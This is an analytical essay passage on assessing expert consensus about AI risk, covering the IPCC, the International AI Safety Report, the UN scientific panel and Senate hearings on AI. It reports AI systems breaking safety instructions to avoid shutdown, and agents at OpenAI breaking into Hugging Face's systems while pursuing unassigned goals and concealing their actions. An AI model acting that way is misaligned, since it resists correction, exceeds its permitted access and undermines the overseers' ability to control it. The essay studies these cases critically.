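The best-known assessments are the six that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has completed since the UN established it in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani, 2025) recommends the IPCC's procedure to AI researchers as a model.

Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses the authors from these nominees based on their expertise and the balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. Each author joins one of three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it, so an expert on ice sheets doesn't assess carbon taxes. The authors meet repeatedly and settle their differences by argument, without voting. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both they and governments comment on the second.

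The authors express remaining uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, and "unlikely" at most 33%. They also grade their confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. A finding that everyone accepts on weak evidence should therefore not get the top grade. This is close to Miller's view that agreement counts for little unless several lines of evidence support it.

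Finally, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can change the wording, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Once governments have approved the summary, they are not supposed to reopen it in the UN's climate negotiations. A delegation that helped negotiate the wording can hardly claim later that the science is unknown. The drawback is that a full assessment takes five years or more.

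### What consensus reports can hide

The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the IPCC in the journal *Science* in 2007 for paying too little attention to extreme outcomes. In Bommasani's summary, authors can most easily agree on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, so their reports may leave out or play down more extreme possibilities.

In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range excluded any rapid future change in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists had no accepted way to calculate it. The IPCC disclosed the exclusion, but a coastal planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have been badly misled, because this gap in scientists' knowledge had made the figure lower.

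In 2006, John Beatty, a philosopher and historian of science, asked how a group of honest geneticists came to conceal their disagreement about safe doses in a 1956 report on radiation. His answer relies on joint acceptance. Members can agree to let a statement stand as the group's position even if some of them privately doubt it, much as a cabinet minister defends a decision she opposed in the meeting. A reader who sees only the joint position can't tell how many members believe it.

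Beatty's problem concerns undisclosed dissent and Oppenheimer's concerns missing information about outcomes, so solving one would not solve the other. A panel could report every member's estimate and still omit a danger that no model covers, or describe the worst case in detail without revealing that half its members think it absurd. The IPCC's rules partly address both criticisms. According to Bommasani, IPCC reports can describe alternative interpretations and attach comments from dissenting authors or reviewers.

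Bommasani notes that experts disagree most about extreme risks from AI, so an assessment limited to points of agreement would be least informative on the question legislators ask most often.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, a year after the first. The report is meant to gather and weigh the evidence on general-purpose AI and to identify where scientists already agree. It makes no policy recommendations.

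Bommasani reports that the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) was produced by 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. According to the credits of a November 2025 update to the report, the secretariat is provided by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

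The contributors to the first edition did not all share the chairman's fears. They included Narayanan and Kapoor, who want to keep extinction probabilities out of policy, and Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought it presupposed the danger. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who both warn of catastrophe, also contributed. No survey sample or list of signatories deliberately covers this range of opinion, so the report has a better claim than most to represent the field.

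Before the 2026 edition was published, the writers took comments from civil society organisations, including the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation, and from companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither the companies nor the governments had to approve the text. The writers therefore avoid a week of negotiating the wording, but no government has committed itself to the findings, so a minister can set them aside more easily than a climate summary that his own delegation approved.

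Bommasani points out that the report's writers may cite work that has not passed peer review. They judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it treats methods, limitations and opposing views. Requiring peer review would exclude much of the relevant evidence, because companies in this field often publish important results on their own websites. But citing unreviewed work makes the report depend more on its writers' judgement.

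The 2025 edition describes a high-level consensus that experts should judge the risk of openly releasing an AI model by how much the release adds to the risk that exists without it. Experts who accept this method still disagree about how much risk a release adds.

On loss of control, the 2025 edition distinguishes experts who consider it implausible, experts who consider it likely, and experts who give it a modest probability but think its severity warrants attention. The 2026 edition again reports widely differing opinions and attributes them to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. It adds that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

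This wording avoids the fault that Beatty described, since nobody could mistake it for a joint position. But it doesn't indicate how many experts hold each view. "Some experts consider it implausible" would be true whether 3% or 45% of them did. The same wording could describe climate science, because a few published abstracts reject human-caused warming. The IPCC attaches a number to the word "likely", and an AI assessment could do the same for "some", even if only by citing the surveys and their flaws.

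### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body by resolution in August 2025. This body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has 40 members from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Their mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so it excludes autonomous weapons.

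Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with Maria Ressa, an investigative journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. At the launch of the panel's preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Ressa told reporters that the panel consists of "40 scientists", although she is a journalist. Her expertise is relevant to a report that also covers misinformation and democracy, but less relevant to a finding about whether engineers can control an AI system. Readers can't tell which members shaped which finding.

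The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement. A disclaimer in the preliminary report describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The next sentence refers to "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous". Neither the disclaimer nor the executive summary identifies the points that some members rejected.

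Ressa described the panel's approach as cautious. The panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule keeps out speculation, but it carries the risk that worried Oppenheimer. If the report omits a danger, readers can't tell whether the panel decided it wasn't real or failed to agree on it.

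The statements about control that passed this test are mostly about missing knowledge. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that science can't guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals on their own) will follow instructions. It also reported cases where they have already failed to do so, including laboratory tests where AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio similarly told Reuters that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

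People who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and people who put it at 50% can both agree that nobody can guarantee safety, which probably explains how 40 people accepted the statement. The statement is still useful because it contradicts anyone who claims that developers have solved the problem. It also supports the weak form of the third of the five claims, that humans could lose control, but it isn't evidence of how likely that is.

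The panel was more informative where it had conflicting data. It cites a US study which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. It also cites a Danish study that found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel suggests that different institutions may explain the difference. A legislator can see what each side of that debate relies on, which is harder for loss of control, where there are no two datasets to compare.

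According to the page presenting the *Preliminary Report*, the panel plans to publish its next annual report in time for a UN meeting in May 2027 and to issue shorter briefs on urgent subjects before then.

### From one incident to a forecast

The first such brief, dated 21 September 2026, covers an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release on the brief, defines loss of control much as the third of the five claims does, by whether people can reliably control an autonomous AI system. Bengio lists three conditions for losing control: an AI system must have a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. He says that all three were present in this incident.

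The panel separates its account of the incident from its discussion of what could follow. Its claims have weaker support the further they go beyond the incident.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agents pursued a goal that their developers had not assigned | The incident |
| Current training methods can lead agents to adopt such goals and conceal their actions | The incident, together with other research |
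| More capable agents may understand today's safeguards and plan around them | Extrapolation |
| Humans will suffer a severe loss of control | No prediction, and no estimate of probability or date |

Whether one accepts the third row depends largely on what kind of failure the incident was. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's distinction between two kinds. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or makes a random mistake, and developers can often reduce such failures by making it more competent. If the system's actions all serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, greater competence makes the problem worse, because the system gets better at pursuing that goal. A sceptic who expects AI to become safer as it improves is thinking of the first kind of failure, but the panel regards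 the incident as a documented example of the second.

The panel's "default interpretation" is the more ordinary one, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. This explanation and the one based on training can both be true, since a misaligned agent still needs a security lapse to exploit. But they suggest different remedies, and only the training explanation gives much reason to worry about systems with better security.

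A single incident can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many comparable agents ran without trouble. The panel also had to rely partly on what the companies chose to reveal. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its web page on the brief, lists the sources as disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. In July the panel had complained that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

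The assessments also define loss of control differently. The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face incident doesn't meet that definition, because people stopped the agents. The UN panel's definition depends only on whether humans can *reliably* stop a system, so by that standard an incident that ended well may still be a bad sign. A witness who tells a committee that AI has "already escaped control" could be using the UN panel's definition while the committee has the International AI Safety Report's in mind.

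The press release is also more dramatic than the brief's careful separation would suggest. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Common Dreams used "unravelling" in its headline. A legislator who read only the headline would not learn that the panel had declined to predict severe loss of control.

### The panel members on fear and knowledge

Several panel members criticised apocalyptic language about AI on the day the panel released the brief. An AFP reporter had asked about public warnings such as those of former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that scientists should work out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Ressa complained that people treat AI risk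 either as the end of everything or as unimportant, and said the truth is more nuanced.

The brief is based on Bengio's distinction between what scientists know about AI risk and what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence. Experts still disagree about the extrapolations. Bengio wanted a rational worldwide discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks, and said that shouting very loudly invites someone else to shout too.

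This does not mean that the panel thinks the danger is small. Bengio signed the 2023 extinction statement and has put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%, but the brief he published as co-chair gives no probability. He may believe his estimate, but he could not show 39 colleagues the evidence for it, and the panel's procedure does not let him publish it in their name.

Barral works for a frontier company, which has an interest in calmer language. Her advice is sound regardless, but a committee should not treat it as neutral testimony that the alarm is exaggerated.

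### Precaution under uncertainty

According to the press release, the panel does not treat uncertainty about severe loss of control as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is precautionary reasoning. Governments adopted its most familiar version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

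The preliminary report gives a reason to think this applies to AI. Governments need evidence to make good decisions, but AI changes so fast that the evidence may arrive too late to act on. The panel calls this an evidence dilemma.

A calculation shows when waiting is a mistake. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent the harm if a government adopts it now, and the danger is real with probability *p*. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger is imaginary. If the danger is real, the government pays *C* later and also suffers an irreversible loss *L*. Waiting costs *p* × (*C* + *L*) on average, so acting now is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*).

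If a safeguard costs $1 billion and the irreversible loss would be $9 billion, the government should act when the probability of the loss exceeds 10%. If the loss would be $99 billion, the threshold falls to 1%, and a safeguard costing $100 million would be worth adopting at a probability of about 0.1%. Experts who disagree widely about the risk could all support the cheaper safeguard.

The same formula shows how precaution can go wrong. If *L* is human extinction and someone treats it as an infinite loss, the threshold is zero, and any possibility, however remote, justifies any expense. Cass Sunstein has long argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle are self-defeating because precautions carry risks too. A long halt to AI development might delay the treatments for future pandemics that Andrew Ng expects AI to provide, so a strict precautionary rule would forbid both the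 halt and the development. The calculation also still requires a probability, and when the safeguard is expensive, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask where *p* comes from.

Precaution is therefore most persuasive for measures whose burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent. Most of the practices the panel reviews in its brief are of this kind. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity use incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, and presents these as options without recommending any of them. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was less restrained when the preliminary report came out, telling governments, "Do not wait." That is a political judgement he is entitled to make, but a committee that quotes him should not attribute it to the scientists.

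### Agreement on what to study

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to decide what AI safety researchers should work on. They came from frontier companies, universities, government institutes and civil society. The organisers published the outcome in July as the 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

A draft went to all participants and to a steering committee of 14, and the organisers revised it several times in response to comments. The committee included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The participants sorted research into four areas: assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems after their release, and making society more resilient. The last area was added in 2026 because a growing number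 of incidents had shown that prevention sometimes fails.

On loss of control, the participants want tests that still work when an AI model recognises that it is being tested. They also want clear limits on capabilities that could undermine human control, and ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems.

People who disagree about AI risk can still agree on this list. A researcher who fears extinction wants better tests to catch dangerous models, and a sceptic may want the same tests to show that the fear is groundless. The organisers also chose a subject on which rivals lose little by cooperating, which they compare to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information while competing for customers. Researchers also rarely object to more funding for their field.

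The Singapore Consensus is an agreement about research priorities, as its full title indicates. A witness who cites it as proof that experts agree on the size of the risk would be misusing it. It contains some alarming forecasts, including that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years. But the organisers did not poll participants on these statements, and a poll of people at an AI safety conference would have had a fairly strong selection effect anyway.

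The Singapore document, the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel also overlap too much to count as independent confirmations of one another. Bengio chairs the report, co-chairs the panel and sat on the Singapore committee. At least four other members of the UN panel contributed to the 2025 edition of the report, and the Singapore draft drew on the report for its content. Such overlap is hard to avoid with a limited number of specialists, but it means that all three could share the same mistakes.

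### Whether a conference should build consensus

In October 2025, Bommasani argued that AI policy needs scientists to produce evidence, synthesise it, and agree on what it means. Scientists produce evidence at conferences and in companies, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best available synthesis. He found no established process for reaching agreement, and proposed that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should provide one.

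He favors NeurIPS because researchers respect it and because it reaches far more people than could sit on any expert panel, with more than 16,000 attending in person in 2024. He rejects the international AI summits as an alternative because politicians dominate them. As evidence, he compares speeches by two US vice-presidents. Kamala Harris spoke in 2023 of threats to humanity as a whole, while J.D. Vance said in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

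He suggests starting small. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, accept papers that try to resolve conflicting evidence, and hold debates on disputed questions, with surveys of the researchers before and after. He also picks modest subjects. One is which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on, since EU law requires tests that reflect "the state of the art" without settling what that is. Another is whether the law should single out models by the computing power used to train them, as a US executive order did at 10²⁶ operations. Researchers disagree about how well computing power indicates danger.

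Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers are too divided for this. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, he says, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because climate scientists had decades of temperature records that kept showing the same trend. Meetings helped them state their agreement, but they agreed mainly because of the data. His own topics are promising because researchers can run experiments on them. But NeurIPS would face the same lack of data on the probability of extinction as the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose participants hardly changed their views in eight weeks.

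The choice of NeurIPS has drawbacks too. Bommasani acknowledges that the AI industry helps to fund the conference, is well represented in its leadership and sends many of its attendees. He believes conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do in paper review. But a reviewer with a conflict can step aside, and it is not clear who would be left if everyone with an interest in AI regulation did so. NeurIPS also has few of the economists, security specialists and social scientists whose knowledge bears on most of the five claims. Its members are the right people to ask whether a test of an AI model is valid, but they have no special standing on whether society should accept the remaining risk, and Bommasani sensibly leaves such questions out.

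He worries that parallel efforts would fragment the consensus. But separate groups help outsiders, because agreement between bodies with different members and funders is harder to explain by a shared bias. A single body set up to produce consensus will also feel some pressure to hide dissent, as the geneticists did.

The proposed surveys are the most useful part of the plan. If NeurIPS asked its researchers the same carefully worded questions every year and published the full spread of answers, outsiders would have a regular count of how many researchers hold each view, whether or not a consensus formed. Bommasani wrote before the UN panel had begun its work, and doubted that it would survive American opposition. The panel has survived so far, with a mandate to document disagreement as well as agreement, but its first report lacked such a count.

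## How hearings choose witnesses and shape what they say

The organisers of a scientific assessment usually publish rules for choosing its authors and try to balance countries and disciplines. Legislators have much more freedom, and they invite the people they want to hear and ask the questions that interest them. A hearing therefore records real expert opinion, but from a group that politicians chose.

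### From invitation to transcript

In the US Congress, a committee's chair decides the subject and date of a hearing. Nobody can testify without an invitation, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committee staff look for suitable people and often interview them before the chair sends the formal letter, so they know roughly what a witness will say. Committees generally try to hear a range of views. But they may invite witnesses "expressing only particular points of view", and they sometimes add a celebrity to attract the press.

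The minority party has some say in who testifies. In the Senate, a majority of the minority's members on a committee can demand at least one day with witnesses of their choice. They rarely do so formally, because the two parties usually agree on a list. The House has a similar rule, and Davis (2007), in *House Committee Hearings*, writes that its main effect is to give the majority a reason to include minority witnesses from the start. The majority still decides when the minority's witnesses appear and for how long. The Congressional Research Service (2013) points out that it can also hold them to the announced subject.

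These rules protect disagreement between parties, but not necessarily between experts. If the Democrats and Republicans on a committee all worry about AI, neither side has much reason to invite a researcher who thinks the worry is overblown.

Witnesses then file a written statement, which the Senate requires at least a day before the hearing. Under the House's "truth in testimony" rule, witnesses from outside government must also attach a CV and disclose recent federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The rule doesn't cover shares, and the Senate as a whole has no equivalent.

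At the hearing, each witness gives a spoken summary, usually about five minutes long, and members take turns asking questions for a fixed time. Five minutes is enough for perhaps 700 words, so a careful witness has to leave most of the evidence and many of the reservations in the written version. Heitshusen (2017) notes in *Senate Committee Hearings* that Senate committees must publish a transcript or recording of every public meeting.

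A select committee of the British Parliament starts by publishing the questions it wants to answer and inviting written evidence from anyone. It normally publishes the submissions it accepts, then chooses some people to question in person. A sceptic who isn't invited to testify can therefore still get an argument on the record. But companies and campaign groups have more time and reason to write in than a researcher with no strong view, so counting the submissions for and against a claim would be a misleading measure of expert opinion.

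### What a hearing is for

Legislators hold hearings partly to learn things. Ban, Park and You argue in *Hearings on the Hill*, their book on congressional witnesses, that hearings also let committees control how the public hears about a subject. Committee members can use witnesses to draw attention to a problem or build support for a solution they already favour.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, was open about using testimony to support his proposals. At the end of a hearing in September 2023, he told the witnesses that he could go through his proposed framework for AI law and "tie the proposals to specific comments" by Sam Altman and others who had testified. He may well have learned from those comments too, but a senator who matches testimony to proposals this way will find more use for the comments that fit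 them.

Senators' offices can also give different accounts of the same hearing. After one in July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, which opened with his warning to "beware of what it will do if we don't do something to control it" and then turned to election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the office of his Republican counterpart, Senator Josh Hawley, concentrated on Big Tech's role in smaller AI companies, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. A voter who read only one release would have a poor idea of what the witnesses had discussed.

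None of these purposes requires a fair sample. A senator who wants to know whether AI could help someone make a virus should ask a person who has tested this, not a computer scientist picked at random. A famous witness brings more publicity than a typical one, and a committee building a case for a bill needs people who support it. Each invitation may be sensible, but outsiders can't infer from it how many of the witness's colleagues agree.

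### Who testified to Congress from 1960 to 2018

Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses from 74,082 congressional hearings, though about 3% of the witnesses had no recorded affiliation. They matched the affiliations against a list of about a million organisations and sorted the witnesses into 18 types, ten of which appear in the table. The last column comes from a narrower analysis of House legislative hearings, which compared those on a specific bill with those that had no bill before them.

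| Type of witness | Share of all witnesses | Larger share of the panel when |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | There is no bill |
| State and local government | 10.6% | No clear difference |
| Congress and its agencies | 9.8% | No clear difference |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | There is a bill |
| Corporations | 8.9% | There is no bill |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | There is no bill |
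| Nonprofits | 7.5% | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | There is a bill |
| Individual citizens | 2.8% | No clear difference |
| Labour unions | 2.3% | There is a bill |

Corporations, trade associations and farming groups together supplied 17% of the witnesses, twice as many as think tanks and universities.

Ban and her colleagues explain the last column by what committees want at each stage. Before a chair has committed to a bill, members are free to learn, so they turn to officials and researchers. Once there is a bill to defend, they need to know who will support it and who will be angry, so they hear from groups with many members. Hearings on a bill also have more witnesses, from a wider mix of organisations. Experts therefore tend to appear while politicians are still making up their minds, which is encouraging. But corporations also appear more often at that stage,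 when their account of a new technology may have the most influence.

Party politics also affects the choice of witnesses. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rose by about two. The drop in officials came mainly in hearings on subjects the president cared about. House majorities seem to avoid giving a rival president's staff a platform and to look for expertise elsewhere.

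The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology until a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. In the two House committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24% relative to the trend in other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find and judge scientists. This seems plausible, but the evidence comes from only two committees, and the House also cut committee staff in 1995. If they are right, committees with few technical staff will struggle to find AI experts who are not already famous.

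The researchers also tried to measure what each type of witness contributes by counting words associated with analysis in House transcripts. Among witnesses, officials and researchers used the most of these words, and individual citizens and religious groups used the fewest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. In hearings on climate change, the types of witness who used more of these words also cited more research, so the measure probably reflects a real difference between them, though it can't show whether what they said was true.

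More importantly for the question of consensus, the data show where witnesses worked but not what they believed. The researchers did not estimate ideology because they had too little reliable information. Bengio and Narayanan disagree about whether the probability of an AI catastrophe should influence policy, but both would count as university witnesses. A committee that invited only professors could therefore still hear only one side.

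### Six Senate hearings on AI

The data end in 2018, before Congress took much interest in advanced AI. In 2023 and 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". Three were about rules for AI in general, and the others covered journalism, election deepfakes and the experiences of industry insiders. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages of about three lines by theme and looked for beliefs that senators shared with people from the industry.

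She found three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead because they build American values into the technology. In her view, these beliefs made present harms seem worth accepting and strict regulation seem futile or even unpatriotic.

Leach also reports that senators often repeated claims about benefits without the witnesses' qualifications. In her best example, Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that its current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", as if AI were already doing it. Another example is weaker, because Senator Dick Durbin spoke of AI's "positive potential", which keeps the qualification. Leach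 doesn't count how often senators dropped qualifications, so her evidence shows that it happened but not that it was typical.

She describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In one place she gives the figure as "ten of sixteen", but elsewhere she gives the total as 21, and her appendix lists 21 people. Her own labels in the appendix show a more mixed group.

| Leach's label | Witnesses | Examples |
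|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
| Technology industry and another field | 3 | Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog |
| Media companies and associations | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
| State government | 1 | David Scanlan of New Hampshire |

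Industry's share is 38% on the strictest count, 52% with the mixed cases and 62% with former employees as well. Industry was easily the largest group, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. We also can't infer what witnesses think of the industry from their links to it. Mitchell, for instance, demanded more disclosure from AI companies in a co-written reply to the pause letter.

The table also shows that none of the 21 witnesses worked for the federal government, which Leach doesn't discuss. Federal officials made up a quarter of all congressional witnesses from 1960 to 2018, a rate that would have meant about five here. No labour unions were represented either. The senators therefore heard mostly from people who build AI, study it or compete with it, and from nobody who would have to enforce a federal AI law.

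Leach is openly critical of the industry, which affects her method as well as her tone. She set out to find beliefs that rest on old ideas of technological progress or on the industry's view of the public interest, which made it likely that she would find some. She also states as fact that AI models copy rather than learn, which many AI researchers would dispute. She presents the beliefs as passing from industry to senators, but some of her quotations are in the wrong order for that. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", and the Nvidia executive she quotes using the same image testified at the third. Senators and executives evidently shared the belief, but these quotations don't show who got it from whom.

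Her three themes also leave out danger, even though Blumenthal talked about extinction in his opening remarks at the second hearing. She claims he was unwilling to consider rules that would slow AI's development, but in the same remarks he proposed requiring licences for companies doing high-risk AI work. Anyone who relied on her paper alone would miss how alarmed participants were at some of these hearings.

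### Three worried witnesses

The second hearing, on 25 July 2023, is a good example of a panel whose agreement depended on who was invited. The witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Amodei and Bengio had signed the extinction statement two months earlier, and Bengio and Russell had signed the pause letter in March. The subcommittee could therefore have known before inviting them that all three took catastrophic risk seriously.

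The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that their opening statements differed more than a summary would suggest.

| Witness | Danger he stressed | Timing | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | People using AI to make biological weapons | Two to three years | Secure supply chains, compulsory safety tests, money for the science of testing |
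| Bengio | Misuse, and loss of control of superhuman AI | Human-level AI in "a few years or decades" | Licences, safety research, defences against rogue AI |
| Russell | Loss of control over machines more powerful than people | No date | A kill switch, recalls of systems that break the rules, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill |

Amodei spoke mainly about the second of the five claims (large-scale harm), Russell mainly about the third (loss of control), and Bengio about both. None of them put a probability on extinction in his opening statement. Bengio later estimated that good regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI by "maybe a factor of 100", but he didn't give the starting probability.

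With only a few minutes to speak, Amodei used his spoken statement for medium-term risks, though his written testimony also covered short-term and long-term ones. He cited a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, which found that AI tools could already supply some of the missing knowledge for making bioweapons, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He said that his warning about the next two or three years was an extrapolation from that study, but the senators had no second biosecurity expert in the room to tell them whether the extrapolation was reasonable.

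Blumenthal called the witnesses "three true experts" and their views "objective, fact-based". He then overstated their agreement. "I think all of you agree we're not decades away," he said of superhuman AI, and suggested it was perhaps only a couple of years off. He followed this with a question about countermeasures, which left the witnesses no obvious opening to object. Amodei replied that truly autonomous AI might take somewhat longer than the two or three years he had given for biological risks. Bengio began with "I completely agree", then said the timeline was very uncertain and "could also be a couple of decades". Russell didn't mention the timeline in his answer.

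Leach noticed the same habit of dropping qualifications in senators, but here the claim was about danger. Bengio had said "years or decades" less than two hours earlier, and Blumenthal mentioned only years. The transcript contains both the supposed agreement and the correction, but someone looking for a quotation could easily stop before the correction.

Blumenthal also found agreement on a legal question. He wanted private citizens to be able to sue AI companies, because regulators can fall under the influence of the industries they oversee. He acknowledged that the witnesses weren't lawyers, said he hoped they would support the idea, and then said, "I see nodding heads, for the record." Those nods show only that two computer scientists and a company executive were willing to go along with the chairman on a point of law. The witnesses nodded again later when he asked whether companies should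 have to report serious failures. Their experience was relevant to that question, and both Amodei and Russell explained why they agreed.

On another question, whether to pause AI development, he did not ask for opinions, even though two people sitting in front of him had signed the letter demanding a pause. He observed that some experts wanted one, said "I don't think it's going to happen," and moved on to foreign competition.

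Other senators asked the witnesses about subjects further from their expertise. Hawley asked Amodei about Chinese components and a possible invasion of Taiwan, and Amodei replied that he didn't know much about the components and wasn't an economist. When Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked how songwriters would make a living, Russell said he was no expert on copyright and recommended a colleague for a future hearing. Another witness might have guessed, and the guess would have appeared in the transcript under the same impressive job title.

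Questions can also bring out information a witness would not have volunteered. Hawley got Amodei to confirm that Google had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. Even the House's disclosure rule would not clearly have required him to reveal the investment.

Agreement among three experts is poor evidence of agreement in their field unless someone chose them without regard to their views. In the AI Impacts survey three months later, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome. If we call those researchers worried and pick three researchers at random, the chance that all three are worried is about 5% (0.38 cubed), and the chance that none is worried is about 24% (0.62 cubed). The other 71% of panels would be mixed. A chair who invites witnesses by name can assemble any of these panels.

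In this case the chair's choice had a reasonable explanation. Blumenthal said that the hearing was meant to prepare the ground for legislation, and people who have spent years studying a danger are a natural source of ideas for reducing it. The two leading senators also agreed unusually closely, so the minority had little reason to bring in an opponent. In *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’*, Aguirre (2023) praised the committee on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for consulting "thoughtful, leading experts", two of whom had signed the institute's letter. If Yann LeCun had been one of the three witnesses, the senators would have heard him flatly reject such fears. He did testify in the Senate two months later, but to a different committee.

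### The AI Insight Forums

Only five of the subcommittee's eleven members came to the July hearing. Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, wanted many more senators to learn about AI quickly. Between September and December 2023, he and three colleagues from both parties held nine "AI Insight Forums", which senators could attend but the public and press could not.

The first forum included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman, Bill Gates and other technology leaders, along with union officials, civil rights advocates and a few researchers. More than 60 senators reportedly attended. The later forums were smaller and covered subjects such as jobs, elections and copyright. One, on "guarding against doomsday scenarios", included Bengio and Russell, but also Andrew Ng, who thinks such fears are misplaced. Participants in that closed meeting held a wider range of opinions on the subject than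 the witnesses at the public hearing in July.

Outsiders can learn only a little about what happened at the forums. There is no transcript, because the forums were not committee hearings and the rule about publishing one didn't apply. Schumer's office published short written statements by the participants, the senators issued a policy report in May 2024, and the website Tech Policy Press compiled its own account.

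In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, consider the secrecy a serious mistake. They had objected to Schumer's plan in a letter in June 2023. They argue that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess the executives' claims. They say the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. They point out that even the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, where Rotenberg testified, recognised the importance of public hearings.

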